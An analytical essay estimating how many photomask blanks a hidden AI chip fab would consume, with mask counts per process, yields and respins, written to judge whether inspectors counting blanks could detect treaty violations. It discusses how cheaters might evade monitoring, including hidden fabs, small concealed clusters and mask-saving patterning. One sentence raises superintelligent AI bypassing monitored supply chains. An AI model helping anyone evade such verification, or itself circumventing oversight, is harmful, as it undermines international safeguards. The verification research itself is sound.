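# Mask blank demand of a clandestine AI chip fab compared with world shipments

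## What a mask blank is and why an inspector might count them

A chip factory, or fab, builds a processor layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer, using light to print each layer's pattern. The light gets its pattern from a plate called a photomask, mask or reticle. A mask blank is this plate before it is patterned, a square of very flat glass coated with one or more thin films. Every chip design needs its own set of masks, called a mask set, with dozens of masks for a leading-edge processor. Only a handful of companies make the blanks.

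Mask blanks could matter to any agreement that limits AI through its hardware. A party that wanted to cheat might run an undeclared chip factory, or hidden fab, which would need blanks like any other fab. Inspectors might notice that some blanks were missing if they knew how many the world's suppliers had shipped and how many the declared mask shops had used. Whether they noticed would depend on how many blanks the hidden fab used in a year and how accurately the inspectors could count the rest.

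### From polished glass to the scanner

The standard plate is six inches square and a quarter of an inch thick (152 by 152 by 6.35 mm). The blank maker polishes the glass, deposits the films in a vacuum chamber, inspects the result and often adds resist, a polymer that changes where an electron beam strikes it. AGC's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography (EUV) Mask Blanks*, the product page of a Japanese glass company, lists a flatness of 50 nm for both sides of the plate. On a field a hundred meters long, the same proportion would allow bumps of about a thirtieth of a millimeter.

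The blank then goes to a mask shop, which may belong to the chipmaker or to an outside firm. The shop cannot start until the chip's designers send it their finished design, a step called tape-out. Software breaks the design into layers and distorts the shapes to cancel the distortions that printing will introduce. An electron-beam writer takes many hours to draw one layer's shapes in the resist. Technicians develop the resist, etch away the film where the resist no longer covers it, and clean the plate. The plate is now a mask, though it may not yet be usable.

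An inspection machine looks for places where the plate differs from the design, and a repair tool removes stray material or deposits what is missing. An instrument then simulates the image that the repaired spot would project onto a wafer, to confirm that the flaw will not print, according to the *Photomask Inspection Guide* from Averroes, a company that sells inspection software. If the shop knows where the blank itself has flaws, it can shift the whole pattern so that light-absorbing film covers them, as Averroes' *Future Proofing Photomask Quality for 3nm and Beyond* explains. If these methods fail, the shop scraps the plate and starts again on a new blank. The mask yield is the share of masks started that are good enough to deliver.

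The shop may then mount a pellicle, a thin membrane on a frame that holds it a few millimeters above the pattern. Dust then lands on the membrane instead of the mask, where it is out of focus and does not print. Pellicles for the most advanced machines are fragile. The Averroes guide notes that they are also largely opaque to the light of ordinary inspection tools, so rechecking a mask is awkward once its pellicle is on.

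Finally, the mask goes into a scanner, the machine that exposes wafers. The scanner shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its size and prints it on one patch of the wafer after another. The largest patch measures 26 by 33 mm. A big AI processor nearly fills it, and a standard wafer has room for about sixty. The same masks can therefore be used to print a thousand wafers, which would carry about sixty thousand processors before losses to defects. The fab periodically checks its masks for haze, dirt and damage and replaces some of them, but the number of masks depends far more on the number of designs and layers than on the number of chips. A very productive fab can therefore buy relatively few blanks, which makes counting them less useful to an inspector.

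### Two kinds of blank

Optical lithography, also called deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, mainly uses light with a wavelength of 193 or 248 nm. This light passes through quartz, so an optical blank is a plate of pure quartz glass coated with either chrome or a phase-shift film. Chrome blocks the light, while a phase-shift film lets a few percent of it through with the wave inverted. At the edge of a shape, the inverted light cancels stray light from the clear area next to it, which sharpens the printed edge.

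EUV (extreme ultraviolet) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Glass and air both absorb this light, so the scanner needs mirrors and a vacuum, as Averroes' *EUV Defect Detection Challenges and AI Solutions* notes, and the mask must also be a mirror. Its blank starts as a plate of glass that barely expands when warmed, because any light the mask doesn't reflect heats it. The blank maker coats the glass with 40 to 50 pairs of molybdenum and silicon films. Each pair reflects very little light, but the reflections add up if the light travels one extra wavelength to reach the next pair and return. That extra distance is twice the thickness of a pair, so each pair should be about half of 13.5 nm, or 6.75 nm, thick. Small corrections for angle and refraction bring this to about 7 nm, which makes the whole stack 280 to 350 nm thick. The stack reflects roughly two thirds of the light.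 An absorber film lies on top, and the mask shop etches it away wherever the mask should reflect.

The mirror makes these blanks hard to produce. A speck or pit under the mirror's films bends every film above it, and a repair tool cannot reach it. The light also arrives about six degrees off the perpendicular, so a bump moves the image sideways. Because the scanner shrinks the pattern fourfold, a height error of 50 nm shifts the printed pattern by 50 × tan 6° ÷ 4, or 1.3 nm, which is a significant share of the error that a leading-edge layer can tolerate.

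Wavelength also decides how many masks a dense layer takes. The finest half-pitch that a scanner can print in one exposure, meaning half the distance from one line to the next, is

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k cannot fall below 0.25. The best optical scanners, with 193 nm light and an aperture of 1.35, stop at about 36 nm. An EUV scanner with an aperture of 0.33 stops at about 10 nm. A fab that has only optical scanners and wants a denser layer must split it over two or more masks and print them in turn. This is multi-patterning, and it lets a chipmaker spend masks in place of an EUV machine. A hidden fab might well have to make that trade, since a single company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds every EUV scanner. It would then use optical blanks, and more of them per design.

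### Why a hidden fab would matter

Frontier AI takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which governments can count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty based on such counting. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Any cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 data center chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Inspectors would track each new AI chip from the fab to such a facility. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this kind of chip registry with the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of fissile material, and notes that fewer than two dozen facilities made chips below 14 nm as of 2023.

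The accounts are only as reliable as their coverage of chip sources. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, write that if no new chip can enter untracked channels, inspectors have to search for hidden computing sites only once, when the agreement begins. A hidden fab would keep supplying such sites, which are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a facility of about 10,000 H100-equivalents is mostly detectable if its owner makes no effort to conceal it, and that the odds of detection drop sharply below that size. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter shipping container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that many verification approaches "require that secret AI chip production be infeasible".

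For now, a clandestine fab would probably be hard to build. Scher and Thiergart expect that tracking critical equipment such as EUV scanners could prevent covert production for years. In their treaty notes, Scher and colleagues describe the supply chain as "hard to clandestinely replicate", though they acknowledge that China has an emerging one of its own. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a new manufacturing method that doesn't need massive fabs is unlikely in the near term, because chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature.

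Koopmanschap and Barten agree that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, because nobody can secretly build a plant of the required size and complexity. But they expect this barrier to weaken as better algorithms lower the compute threshold, the amount of computing above which a party could break the agreement. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of capability shrinks by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at a factor of 3, a job that needs 10,000 chips now would need about 370 in three years, and a small fab, or one with an older process, might then be enough.

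Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden data centers would defeat inspectors before hidden fabs would, because a fab stays larger and easier to spot than the data centers it would supply. They may well be right, but the ranking rests on judgment, since they work out the cooling equipment and power draw for data centers of different sizes and do nothing comparable for fabs. Scher and Thiergart worry that superintelligent AI systems could devise new ways to make advanced chips and so bypass whatever part of the supply chain inspectors are watching.

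A falling threshold has an odd effect on blanks. A fab that needs to turn out fewer chips buys fewer wafers, draws less power and fits in a smaller building, yet it still needs a complete mask set for each design. Its demand for blanks should therefore shrink less than most of its other traces. (An older process pulls the other way, because it has fewer dense layers to print.)

### What the proposals would have inspectors watch

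Under Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the treaty's technical body would coordinate monitoring of fabs and of "key inputs to chip production" to prevent an unmonitored supply chain. Any plant it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Transfers of chipmaking equipment, even between parties, would need the consensus of the treaty's Executive Council. The article leaves the monitoring methods to a future annex, but its notes suggest starting with high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor), processor fabrication, the later assembly steps, and inputs such as EUV scanners. Neither the article nor its notes mention masks or blanks, though "key inputs" is broad enough to cover them.

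Scher and Thiergart go further down the supply chain. They list a registry of production facilities, chain-of-custody records, and fab inspections that include inventory audits. They also propose that intelligence agencies and an international body track major parts of the chain, from raw materials to EUV machines and clean room components. They rate this last measure as moderately feasible, with one to three years of development, and leave its details to future work. It would cover blanks, though they do not name them. They caution that raw materials may not be specific enough to AI to be worth tracking, and this doubt applies fully to blanks, because the same blank can become a mask for a phone processor or for an AI accelerator. A count can therefore show that blanks are missing but not what they were used to print.

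Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concentrate on how parties use chips. One of their goals is to verify that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips, which they would do with security features in the chips, custody records, whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. Their supplementary mechanisms include information from data center suppliers, which resembles a blank count, but none of these mechanisms counts masks or blanks. They mention masks in a footnote, for another purpose. A person with experience in hardware manufacturing told them that many people in a company would by default know of a change to an existing chip's mask, because it requires software-enforced approvals and several layers of sign-off. That would help expose a secret design at a declared fab, but it would help less at a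 hidden fab, where the owner picks the staff.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restrictions on material inputs, such as silicon wafers, alongside surveillance for new fabs and limits on equipment such as EUV machines. Like mask blanks, wafers are consumables that a fab keeps needing, but wafer use rises and falls with output, and ordinary chipmaking consumes them in vast quantities.

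The broadest survey is by Koopmanschap and Barten, who sorted the measures in eight proposals into tables. Six of the eight include tracking of chip production, three include fab inspections, and two include export controls on fab equipment. No row covers masks, blanks or any other material. A missing row is weak evidence that nobody has had the idea, because the tables group many measures under broad headings, and Scher and Thiergart's tracking of raw materials has no row of its own. Still, none of these lists includes masks, blanks or pellicles as things to count.

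There is a reasonable case for having inspectors count mask blanks as well. An EUV scanner bought before the agreement keeps working for years, but every new chip design requires new blanks, which come in a standard size from few suppliers. The strength of the case depends on how many blanks a clandestine fab would use compared with world shipments.

### The calculation

Let M be the number of masks that the hidden fab's designs need, R the average number of times that the fab has each of them made in a year (1 if it never revises or replaces any), and Y the mask yield. The blanks it uses in the year are then

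B = M × R ÷ Y

An analyst has to calculate B separately for EUV and optical masks because they differ in yield and in how long they last. In an invented example with 80 masks, an R of 1.5 and a yield of 75 percent, the mask shop must start 160 blanks to deliver 120 good masks.

Inspectors would look for those 160 plates in the gap between the blanks that suppliers shipped and the blanks that declared users could account for. Even when nobody cheats, the gap is never exactly zero, because stock sits in warehouses, plates break and clerks make mistakes. The balance error is the standard deviation of the gap when nobody has diverted anything, and detection depends on how large B is relative to it. If the balance error were 50 blanks a year, 160 missing plates would be more than three standard deviations out and would need an explanation, but if it were 1,000, inspectors couldn't distinguish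 them from ordinary losses and mistakes. There appears to be no current public count of world blank shipments, so the total and its error both have to be estimated, with wide ranges.

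## How many masks one leading-edge logic design needs

M, the number of masks that the hidden fab's designs need, depends on how many masks each design needs. A leading-edge processor needs about 70 to 115, depending on the manufacturing process, the options the designers choose and whether the fab has EUV scanners. Chipmakers rarely publish the number, so most public figures are analysts' estimates, which can differ by 15 or 20 percent for the same process.

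### How the count builds up

The first masks in a set shape the transistors. In the generations known as 7 nm and 5 nm, a transistor is a thin upright fin of silicon with a gate laid across it to switch the current. (The names no longer match any dimension of the transistor, according to WikiChip's *5 nm lithography process*. A smaller number means a newer and denser process.) Some masks print the fins and gates. Many others only open windows in the resist, so that the fab can treat one group of transistors while the resist protects the rest. The windows are large enough to print with a single optical exposure, but a design needs many of these masks because a processor mixes fast transistors that leak current with slower ones that leak less. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading-edge processors, offers up to seven switching voltages for each type of transistor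 at 5 nm, according to *TSMC Unveils Details of 5nm CMOS Production Technology Platform Featuring EUV* (Draper, 2020). Each voltage a design uses may take another mask or two.

The next masks pattern the contacts, tiny metal plugs that join the transistors to the wiring above. The wiring is made of metal layers, which hold horizontal wires, and vias, which are vertical plugs between those layers. Each added level of wiring therefore takes at least two masks, and designers have some choice about how many levels to use. Intel's 18A process has 10 metal layers on the front of the chip in its low-cost version and 14 to 16 in its high-performance version, according to Wccftech, a hardware news site. Going from 10 layers to 16 adds about twelve masks, so two chips from the same production line can have mask sets of quite different sizes.

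The upper levels are coarse enough to print with one optical exposure each. The contacts and the lowest levels of wiring are denser and need multi-patterning, which raises the mask count. Jones, in *The Impact of EUV on the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, uses a cost model from his firm, IC Knowledge, to estimate that a 7 nm process without EUV needs 83 masks. The contacts and lowest vias make up five levels that take three masks each, or 15 in total. A second version of the process prints those levels with five EUV masks, reducing the total to 73. A third version also uses EUV for the densest metal layers, so that nine EUV masks replace 23 optical ones. The difference between the two EUV versions implies that four metal layers had each needed two optical masks. The other 60 of the original 83 masks print the fins, gates, windows and coarser wiring.

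### One metal layer, printed both ways

In December 2019 TSMC described its 5 nm process at IEDM, an annual conference of chip engineers. According to Draper, TSMC compared two versions of a single metal layer, one printed with five optical masks and the other with one EUV mask. TSMC did not give the layer's dimensions, but James, a contributing editor at *Semiconductor Digest*, estimated its pitch (the distance from one wire to the next) at 30 nm.

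The optical half-pitch limit of about 36 nm means that the wires on any one mask must be at least 72 nm apart, center to center. This layer has a half-pitch of 15 nm, so its wires are 30 nm apart. Splitting them between two masks puts neighbors on each mask 60 nm apart, which is still too close. With three masks they are 90 nm apart, which the scanner can print. It still cannot print the narrow gaps where one wire ends and another begins, so the fab makes the wires too long and cuts them with further masks. James allows for "a couple of cut masks", which brings the total to five. A half-pitch of 15 nm is well within the resolution of an EUV scanner, so a single EUV exposure prints the wires and the gaps together.

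James mentions another optical method that would work for the wires, self-aligned quadruple patterning. One mask prints guide lines 120 nm apart. The fab coats the sides of each guide with a thin film and then removes the guide, which leaves two lines in its place. Repeating this leaves four lines for every original guide, at a pitch of 30 nm. The wires then take one mask instead of three, and the layer perhaps three instead of five. However, the method requires many extra deposition and etching steps and produces only regular, parallel lines. It suits contacts and vias less well because they are scattered holes, which Jones assumes an optical fab splits over three masks. A hidden fab short of blanks would have a reason to use self-aligned patterning wherever it could.

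Some EUV masks replace fewer than five optical ones. TSMC's conference paper put the ratio at more than four to one, but the presenter said more than three, according to Jones's report on the chip-industry site SemiWiki. McLellan (2020), in *Details of TSMC's IEDM Presentation on N5*, suspects that some layers would have needed triple patterning and others quadruple.

### Published counts by process

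The same TSMC paper graphs mask counts relative to the company's 16 nm process, which is set to 1. Jones reads the values as about 1.30 for 10 nm, 1.44 for 7 nm and 1.30 for 5 nm. The 5 nm process was the first at TSMC to need fewer masks than the one before it. Converting these ratios into numbers of masks requires an absolute count for at least one process, which the paper does not give.

*Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* (Cutress, 2019) assumes 60 masks at 16 nm as a starting point. McLellan estimated the 5 nm count by eye from the proportions of the graph. WikiChip presents its figures as rough beliefs about the process, and Jones based his on his cost model and his own inquiries.

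| Estimate | 16 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 5 nm without EUV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutress | 60 | 80–85 | 90–95 | 75–80 | over 110 |
| WikiChip | – | – | 87 | 81 | 115 |
| McLellan | – | – | – | 75 | over 100 |
| Jones, cost model | – | – | 83 | 70 | 111 |
| Jones in SemiWiki | – | – | 78 | 70 | – |

TSMC's graph doesn't show which of these is right, because its ratios are consistent with both. If the 5 nm process takes 81 masks, the ratios imply about 62 at 16 nm, 81 at 10 nm and 90 at 7 nm, which is close to what Cutress assumes. If it takes 70, they imply about 54, 70 and 78 at those nodes, and Jones notes that his estimates also reproduce the graph well.

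TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC* (2020), an account of a company symposium, also gives 81 masks for the 5 nm process. It does not quote TSMC for the number, so the figure may not be independent of WikiChip's. The best company figure comes from Nvidia, a TSMC customer. According to 3DTested's *New chip crunch looming?*, Nvidia says that its H100 takes 89 masks, and some other designs exceed 100. TSMC makes the H100, the kind of chip a hidden fab would want to produce, on a variant of its 5 nm process. The H100 count supports the higher estimates, although a big accelerator may have more wiring levels and other options than the typical chip the analysts had in mind.

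WikiChip's explanation of its 81-mask total is inconsistent. It says that 11 to 13 EUV masks replaced about 35 optical ones, but subtracting 35 from 115 and adding 12 gives 92 masks, not 81. The 35 is probably the net saving, since 115 minus 81 is 34. In that case, about 12 EUV masks replaced about 46 optical ones, or nearly four each, which agrees with what TSMC said at the conference.

### How many of the masks are EUV

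Companies have been more open about EUV layers than about total mask counts. TSMC's conference paper says only that the 5 nm process has more than ten EUV layers. According to AnandTech's *TSMC’s 5nm EUV Making Progress*, TSMC had said earlier in 2019 that the process could use EUV on up to 14 layers, compared with four in an improved version of its 7 nm process. Jones expected about 15. EUV layers are a small share of the total because most masks print coarse features, which an optical scanner handles more cheaply. A 5 nm design with 81 masks, 14 of them EUV, needs 67 optical masks.

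The EUV share has since grown. Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, said TSMC's 3 nm process would have more than 20 EUV layers (Tom's Hardware, *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology*). Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC’s 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, put the first version, N3B, at about 25 and its replacement, N3E, at 19. N3B was so dense that some layers needed multi-patterning even with EUV. For N3E, TSMC relaxed the dimensions and went back to single exposures. Patel and Ahmad list six layers where it did so, which would account for the whole difference if each had taken two masks, though the TSMC passage they quote mentions only three.

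Samsung's 3 nm process has 20 EUV layers, its 2 nm process will have a number in the high 20s, and its 1.4 nm process should have more than 30, according to TrendForce's *Samsung’s 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024), which relies on the Korean outlet TheElec. ASML's forecast for the whole industry is similar, with an average of 19 to 21 EUV exposures per advanced logic wafer in 2025 and 25 to 30 in 2030 (Harchandani, *End Markets, Wafer Demand and Lithography Spending*, investor presentation, 2024).

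There appears to be no public total for any of these newer processes. If the optical part of the set stayed at 67 masks, N3E would take about 86 masks in all, N3B about 92, and a 2 nm process with 28 EUV layers about 95. The number of optical masks has probably changed somewhat, so these totals could easily be off by ten.

There also seems to be no mask count for TSMC's two latest processes, N2 and A16. Tom's Hardware lists N2 as entering volume production in the second half of 2025 and A16 in the second half of 2026. A16 moves the power wiring from the front of the chip to the back, a technique called backside power delivery, which also changes the mask count. According to imec, a Belgian research institute, the fab patterns tiny vertical connections through the silicon from the back of the wafer and then adds one or more metal layers there. Intel's 18A already uses backside power delivery,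 and Wccftech lists its backside metal as "3ML+3ML", which probably means three to six layers. At two masks per layer, that would be 6 to 12 more masks, each coarse enough for a single optical exposure.

Moving the power wires to the back also simplifies the front of the chip, because the lowest signal wires no longer have to be so close together. Intel (2026) reports that the wider spacing and single-exposure EUV together cut the number of masks at two of the lowest signal layers by up to 44 percent. It gives no absolute numbers, but a drop from nine masks to five would fit. Backside power would then add a net two to eight masks per design and replace a few EUV masks with optical ones. That puts a 2 nm design with backside power at around 100 masks.

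### What an AI accelerator adds

Chip size alone does not change the number of masks a design needs, because each layer takes one mask regardless of how many copies of the design fit on it. A big AI accelerator nearly fills the exposure field, the 858 mm² area that a scanner prints at once, so its mask carries one copy. A mask for a 100 mm² phone processor can carry eight. The larger chip does make every mask harder to get right, because a flaw in the mask would appear in every chip instead of one in eight.

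When an accelerator is too large for the exposure field, its designers join several dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package. Each die design needs its own mask set, which all copies of that die can share. Patel and Ahmad expect the cost of 3 nm production to push companies toward such packages, with the computing circuits on the newest process and memory or analog circuits on an older one. If a hidden fab paired an 81-mask computing die with an input-output die on a 16 nm process, it would need about 60 more masks, or about 141 in all. It could avoid the extra masks by designing one die that performs all the functions and using several copies of it in each package.

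The dies usually sit on an interposer, a slab that carries the wiring between them. TSMC planned interposers three times the size of the exposure field for 2021 and four times for 2023, TechRadar reports. A scanner has to print an interposer this large in several exposures that join at the edges, and each exposure with a different pattern needs its own mask. A hypothetical interposer with five patterned layers and four exposures per layer would take up to 20 masks, since repeated patterns can share a mask. The features are coarse, so all the masks would be optical. A fab may not need these masks at all, since toolmakers are developing machines with larger fields as well as direct-write tools, which draw a pattern on the wafer without a mask, according to IRDS's industry roadmap *Lithography & Patterning* (2023).

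High-bandwidth memory, a type of DRAM, also goes into the package and needs its own masks. Harchandani puts the average for DRAM at 5 EUV exposures in 2025 and 7 to 10 in 2030. A hidden fab that could obtain finished memory chips would not need these masks. Otherwise, someone would also have to make the memory secretly, which would require at least one more full mask set.

A newer kind of EUV scanner, called high-NA for its larger numerical aperture, changes the number of masks needed, particularly for big dies. Its aperture of 0.55 reduces the smallest half-pitch from about 10 nm to about 6 nm. But the mirror on the mask reflects well only over a narrow range of angles, so the scanner has to shrink the pattern eightfold in one direction instead of fourfold. A mask of the usual size therefore exposes a field of only 26 by 16.5 mm, half the normal area. To print a full-size die, the fab must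 stitch together two exposures, each with its own mask.

A full-size die needs two masks on each high-NA layer, which removes much of the reduction in masks that high-NA would otherwise bring. *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share* (Patel and Koch, 2025) describes an Intel metal layer on which one high-NA exposure replaced three ordinary EUV exposures. On that layer, a small die would go from three masks to one, but a full-size accelerator would go from three to two. On a layer that takes two ordinary EUV masks, the accelerator would need just as many with high-NA. Harchandani's forecast for 2030 counts each of its four to six high-NA exposures as two ordinary ones, so the actual number of exposures would be about 21 to 24. For a full-size die, the second mask on each high-NA layer would bring the number of EUV masks back to 25 to 30.

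Intel and ASML say stitching carries no penalty, but Patel and Koch doubt that chip designers will readily accept it. One alternative is to build accelerators from dies that fit the smaller field. Another, proposed by Intel, is a 6-by-12-inch mask that would print a full-size die in one exposure. Patel and Koch report that ASML might introduce the larger mask early in the next decade, and that nearly every machine for making and handling masks would have to change. The larger blanks would have very few buyers at first, so they would be much easier to account for than standard ones.

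### The route without EUV

A hidden fab without an EUV scanner could make 7 nm chips by a proven method. TSMC's first 7 nm process was entirely optical, and estimates of its mask count range from 78 to 95. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, also has a 7 nm process that relies on multi-patterning, and 3DTested lists it among the causes of rising demand for masks.

Aki Fujimura, chief executive of the mask-software company D2S, said on a 2026 panel that mask counts reached "over 100 in some cases" before EUV arrived at around the 7 nm generation. He added that companies in regions without EUV would have to consider triple or quadruple patterning for 7 nm and below. Semiconductor Engineering published the discussion as *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*.

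At 5 nm, the optical route also takes longer. Jones allows about a day and a half for each exposure and its associated processing, so a wafer would spend about five and a half months in the fab with his 111 optical masks, compared with three and a half months with the 70 masks of his EUV version. Accuracy also suffers because each additional mask has to line up with the earlier ones. Jones writes that a single EUV exposure can reduce the resulting errors in edge position by up to 90 percent. An optical-only fab would probably lose more chips to these errors and have to process more wafers to compensate, but it could use the same masks for the extra wafers.

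The fab could reduce the number of masks in three ways. It could use self-aligned patterning, which takes fewer masks than splitting a layer, as the metal example showed. It could also use inverse lithography, which computes the best mask shapes for a desired image. Germain Fenger of the design-software company Synopsys said on the same panel that this can sometimes print in one exposure a pattern that would otherwise take several. Finally, the fab could use an older process generation. Cutress puts a 28 nm process at 30 to 40 masks, less than half of a 5 nm set, though the chips would be far less efficient.

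### The reference set

A set of 81 masks, 14 of them EUV, is a reasonable basis for the yearly estimate. It represents the 5 nm process, which is the best documented of those that use EUV heavily and has produced AI accelerators such as the H100. A clandestine fab would also be more likely to copy an established process than the newest one. The total may be a little low, since Nvidia's own count is 89, and the EUV count may be a little high, since 14 was TSMC's maximum. The set covers one die design and excludes masks for an interposer, memory or a second die.

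The table compares the reference set with the two optical-only variants. All three totals come from WikiChip, so they rest on the same assumptions. The bracketed ranges span the other estimates and, for the reference set, Nvidia's figure. At 5 nm, a fab without EUV would need 48 more optical masks than one with EUV.

| Process | Total masks | EUV masks | Optical masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm, optical only | 87 (78–95) | 0 | 87 (78–95) |
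| 5 nm with EUV (reference set) | 81 (70–89) | 14 (10–15) | 67 (55–79) |
| 5 nm, optical only | 115 (100–115) | 0 | 115 (100–115) |

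## How often masks are scrapped, revised and replaced

A fab needs more blanks than its designs have masks, because mask shops spoil some plates, designers change their chips after tape-out, and fabs replace worn masks and keep spares. In the formula B = M × R ÷ Y, spoiled plates lower the mask yield Y, and nearly everything else raises R. Mask makers have published average yields, though not recently. Much less is public about the other factors, so some of them are guesses.

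### Scrap in the mask shop

A mask shop uses 1 ÷ 0.94, or 1.06, blanks per delivered mask at a mask yield of 94 percent, and 1.39 at a yield of 72 percent.

Both yields come from a yearly survey of mask makers by the eBeam Initiative, an industry forum for electron-beam technology. The respondents were anonymous and included both captive shops, which belong to a chipmaker, and merchant shops, which sell to outside customers. In 2018 the ten participants had an overall yield of nearly 94 percent and an EUV yield of 72 percent (eBeam Initiative, 2018). *2019 Mask makers' survey conducted by the eBeam Initiative* (Fujimura and Willis, 2019) reported almost the same figures from 11 makers. In the 2020 survey, ten makers put EUV yield at 91 percent.

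| Survey | Mask makers | Overall yield | EUV yield | Blanks per EUV mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10 | nearly 94% | 72% | 1.39 |
| 2019 | 11 | about 94% | 74% | 1.35 |
| 2020 | 10 | – | 91% | 1.10 |

In the reference set, the 67 optical masks would take about 71 blanks at a yield of 94 percent. The 14 EUV masks would take about 19 at the 2018 yield or 15 at the 2020 yield. Scrap at an experienced shop therefore adds only six to ten blanks to the 81 that the set would need without it.

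The optical masks in a 5 nm set probably have a lower yield than the overall figure suggests. That figure is an average across masks of every kind, from more than half a million delivered each year, and most of them are fairly coarse. Fujimura and Willis report that the standard electron-beam writers of the time produced only 30 percent of the masks. Most of the rest came from laser writers, which shops use for less demanding patterns. Finer masks are harder to get right. Ezequiel Russell, who directs mask technology at the memory maker Micron, said on a panel that tighter specifications lower yield even when the features and materials stay the same (Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*).

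Learning probably explains part of the jump in EUV yield from 74 to 91 percent in a single year, since chipmakers were just beginning to use EUV in volume. But the group of participants also changed, and probably only a few made EUV masks, so one shop joining or leaving could have moved the average a lot. There appears to be no public yield figure after 2020. The eBeam Initiative (2025) still surveys the industry, but for opinions on topics such as high-NA scanners and curved mask shapes. Experienced shops have had six more years of practice since the last yield survey, but masks have also become harder to make.

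### Flawed blanks, repairs and returns

EUV yield depends heavily on the blanks. Around 2016, according to Semiconductor Engineering, suppliers had reduced the number of pits and bumps that disturb the mirror on a blank to single digits, from tens of thousands about five years earlier. A shop can live with a few such flaws by shifting the pattern to cover them, but how well this works depends on the layer. Suppose that a fraction f of the pattern reflects light and that a blank has n flaws at random positions. The chance that the absorber happens to cover every flaw is

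chance = (1 − f)ⁿ

On a contact layer, perhaps a tenth of the pattern reflects, so the chance that five flaws all miss the reflecting areas is 59 percent. On a metal layer where half the pattern reflects, it is only 3 percent. The shop can try other positions, and with 100 independent ones to choose from, it would find a good one for the metal layer 96 percent of the time with five flaws, but only 9 percent of the time with ten. The model is crude, because real flaws have a size and neighboring positions give similar results, but it illustrates why a few more flaws can make a blank useless for a metal layer. Harry Levinson, then at the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, told Semiconductor Engineering in the same article that volume production of metal layers with EUV required more low-defect masks.

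A blank that fails for one layer may suit another, so a large mask shop can match its stock of blanks with many orders. A small shop with few orders will have to set more blanks aside. The matching also takes time. Glen Scheid, who manages mask operations at Micron, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Technology Faces A New Set Of Challenges* that a shop must find and characterize all the flaws in a blank before it can begin an EUV order.

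On the same panel, Levinson called the cycle of inspecting and repairing written masks the biggest technical bottleneck. This is partly because inspection tools find a huge number of irregularities, most of which may not matter. Germain Fenger of Synopsys said that shops need to know which ones would print. Inspection with 13.5 nm light helps because it shows the mask as the scanner will image it, but on the earlier panel Christopher Progler of the mask maker Photronics described these tools as very expensive. A shop without one will tend to throw away some good masks and deliver some bad ones.

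Mask shops also use blanks for test patterns, which they write to set the electron beam dose, tune the etching and calibrate the inspection tools. Mask yield figures presumably exclude these plates, and nobody seems to have published how many there are. Five to ten percent of production seems reasonable for an established shop, since it can run many tests on blanks that are too flawed for a product. A new shop would need many more in its first year, while it sets up every machine.

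Customers also send some masks back. In the 2017 survey by the eBeam Initiative, the leading cause of returns was an error in data preparation, at 28 percent. Data preparation is the software work that turns a chip design into instructions for the mask writer. An error there can produce a defect-free plate with the wrong pattern, and the shop must then start again on a new blank. A yield that counts the first plate as delivered will miss this loss. Data preparation was already complicated in 2017, when it took an average of more than 21 hours per mask for the 7 to 10 nm generations. Shops also applied an extra correction for distortions in their own process to 72 percent of masks below 7 nm, compared with just over a third at 11 to 15 nm, and each correction can introduce an error.

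### Revisions after tape-out

The first finished wafers of a new chip, called first silicon, often reveal mistakes, and the designers then order a respin. A full respin changes the transistors and replaces the whole mask set, which counts as 1 set-equivalent. A metal-only respin changes only the wiring. Designers prepare for this by scattering unused logic gates across the chip that they can later connect to correct errors. The fab can also hold back some wafers before the wiring stage and finish them with the new masks, which saves weeks.

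There seems to be no published count of the masks replaced in a metal-only respin, but a rough estimate is possible from the mask set. A chip with 15 levels of wiring has about 30 wiring masks, at two per level. Replacing all of them would take about 0.4 set-equivalents, based on the reference set of 81 masks. A small fix that changes two metal levels and the vias between them could take as few as three masks, or 0.04 set-equivalents.

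EUV masks are likely to be replaced more often than this average suggests. Jones (2018) expected a 5 nm process to use EUV for the contacts, the vias and the densest metal layers, and possibly for cutting the fins. If ten of the 14 EUV masks are for the wiring, a full metal-only respin replaces 71 percent of the EUV masks but only 30 percent of the optical ones. Designers have good reason, though, to put their fixes in the upper levels, where masks are cheaper and easier to make.

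Nearly all projects now need at least one respin. Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, and the Wilson Research Group regularly survey engineers. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), 5 percent of respondents working on custom chips reported first-silicon success, meaning the first version was good enough for production. The share was 14.4 percent in 2024. Siemens EDA's *Part 12* (2023), a post on the 2022 survey, gives 24 percent for that year and about 30 percent for the previous two decades.

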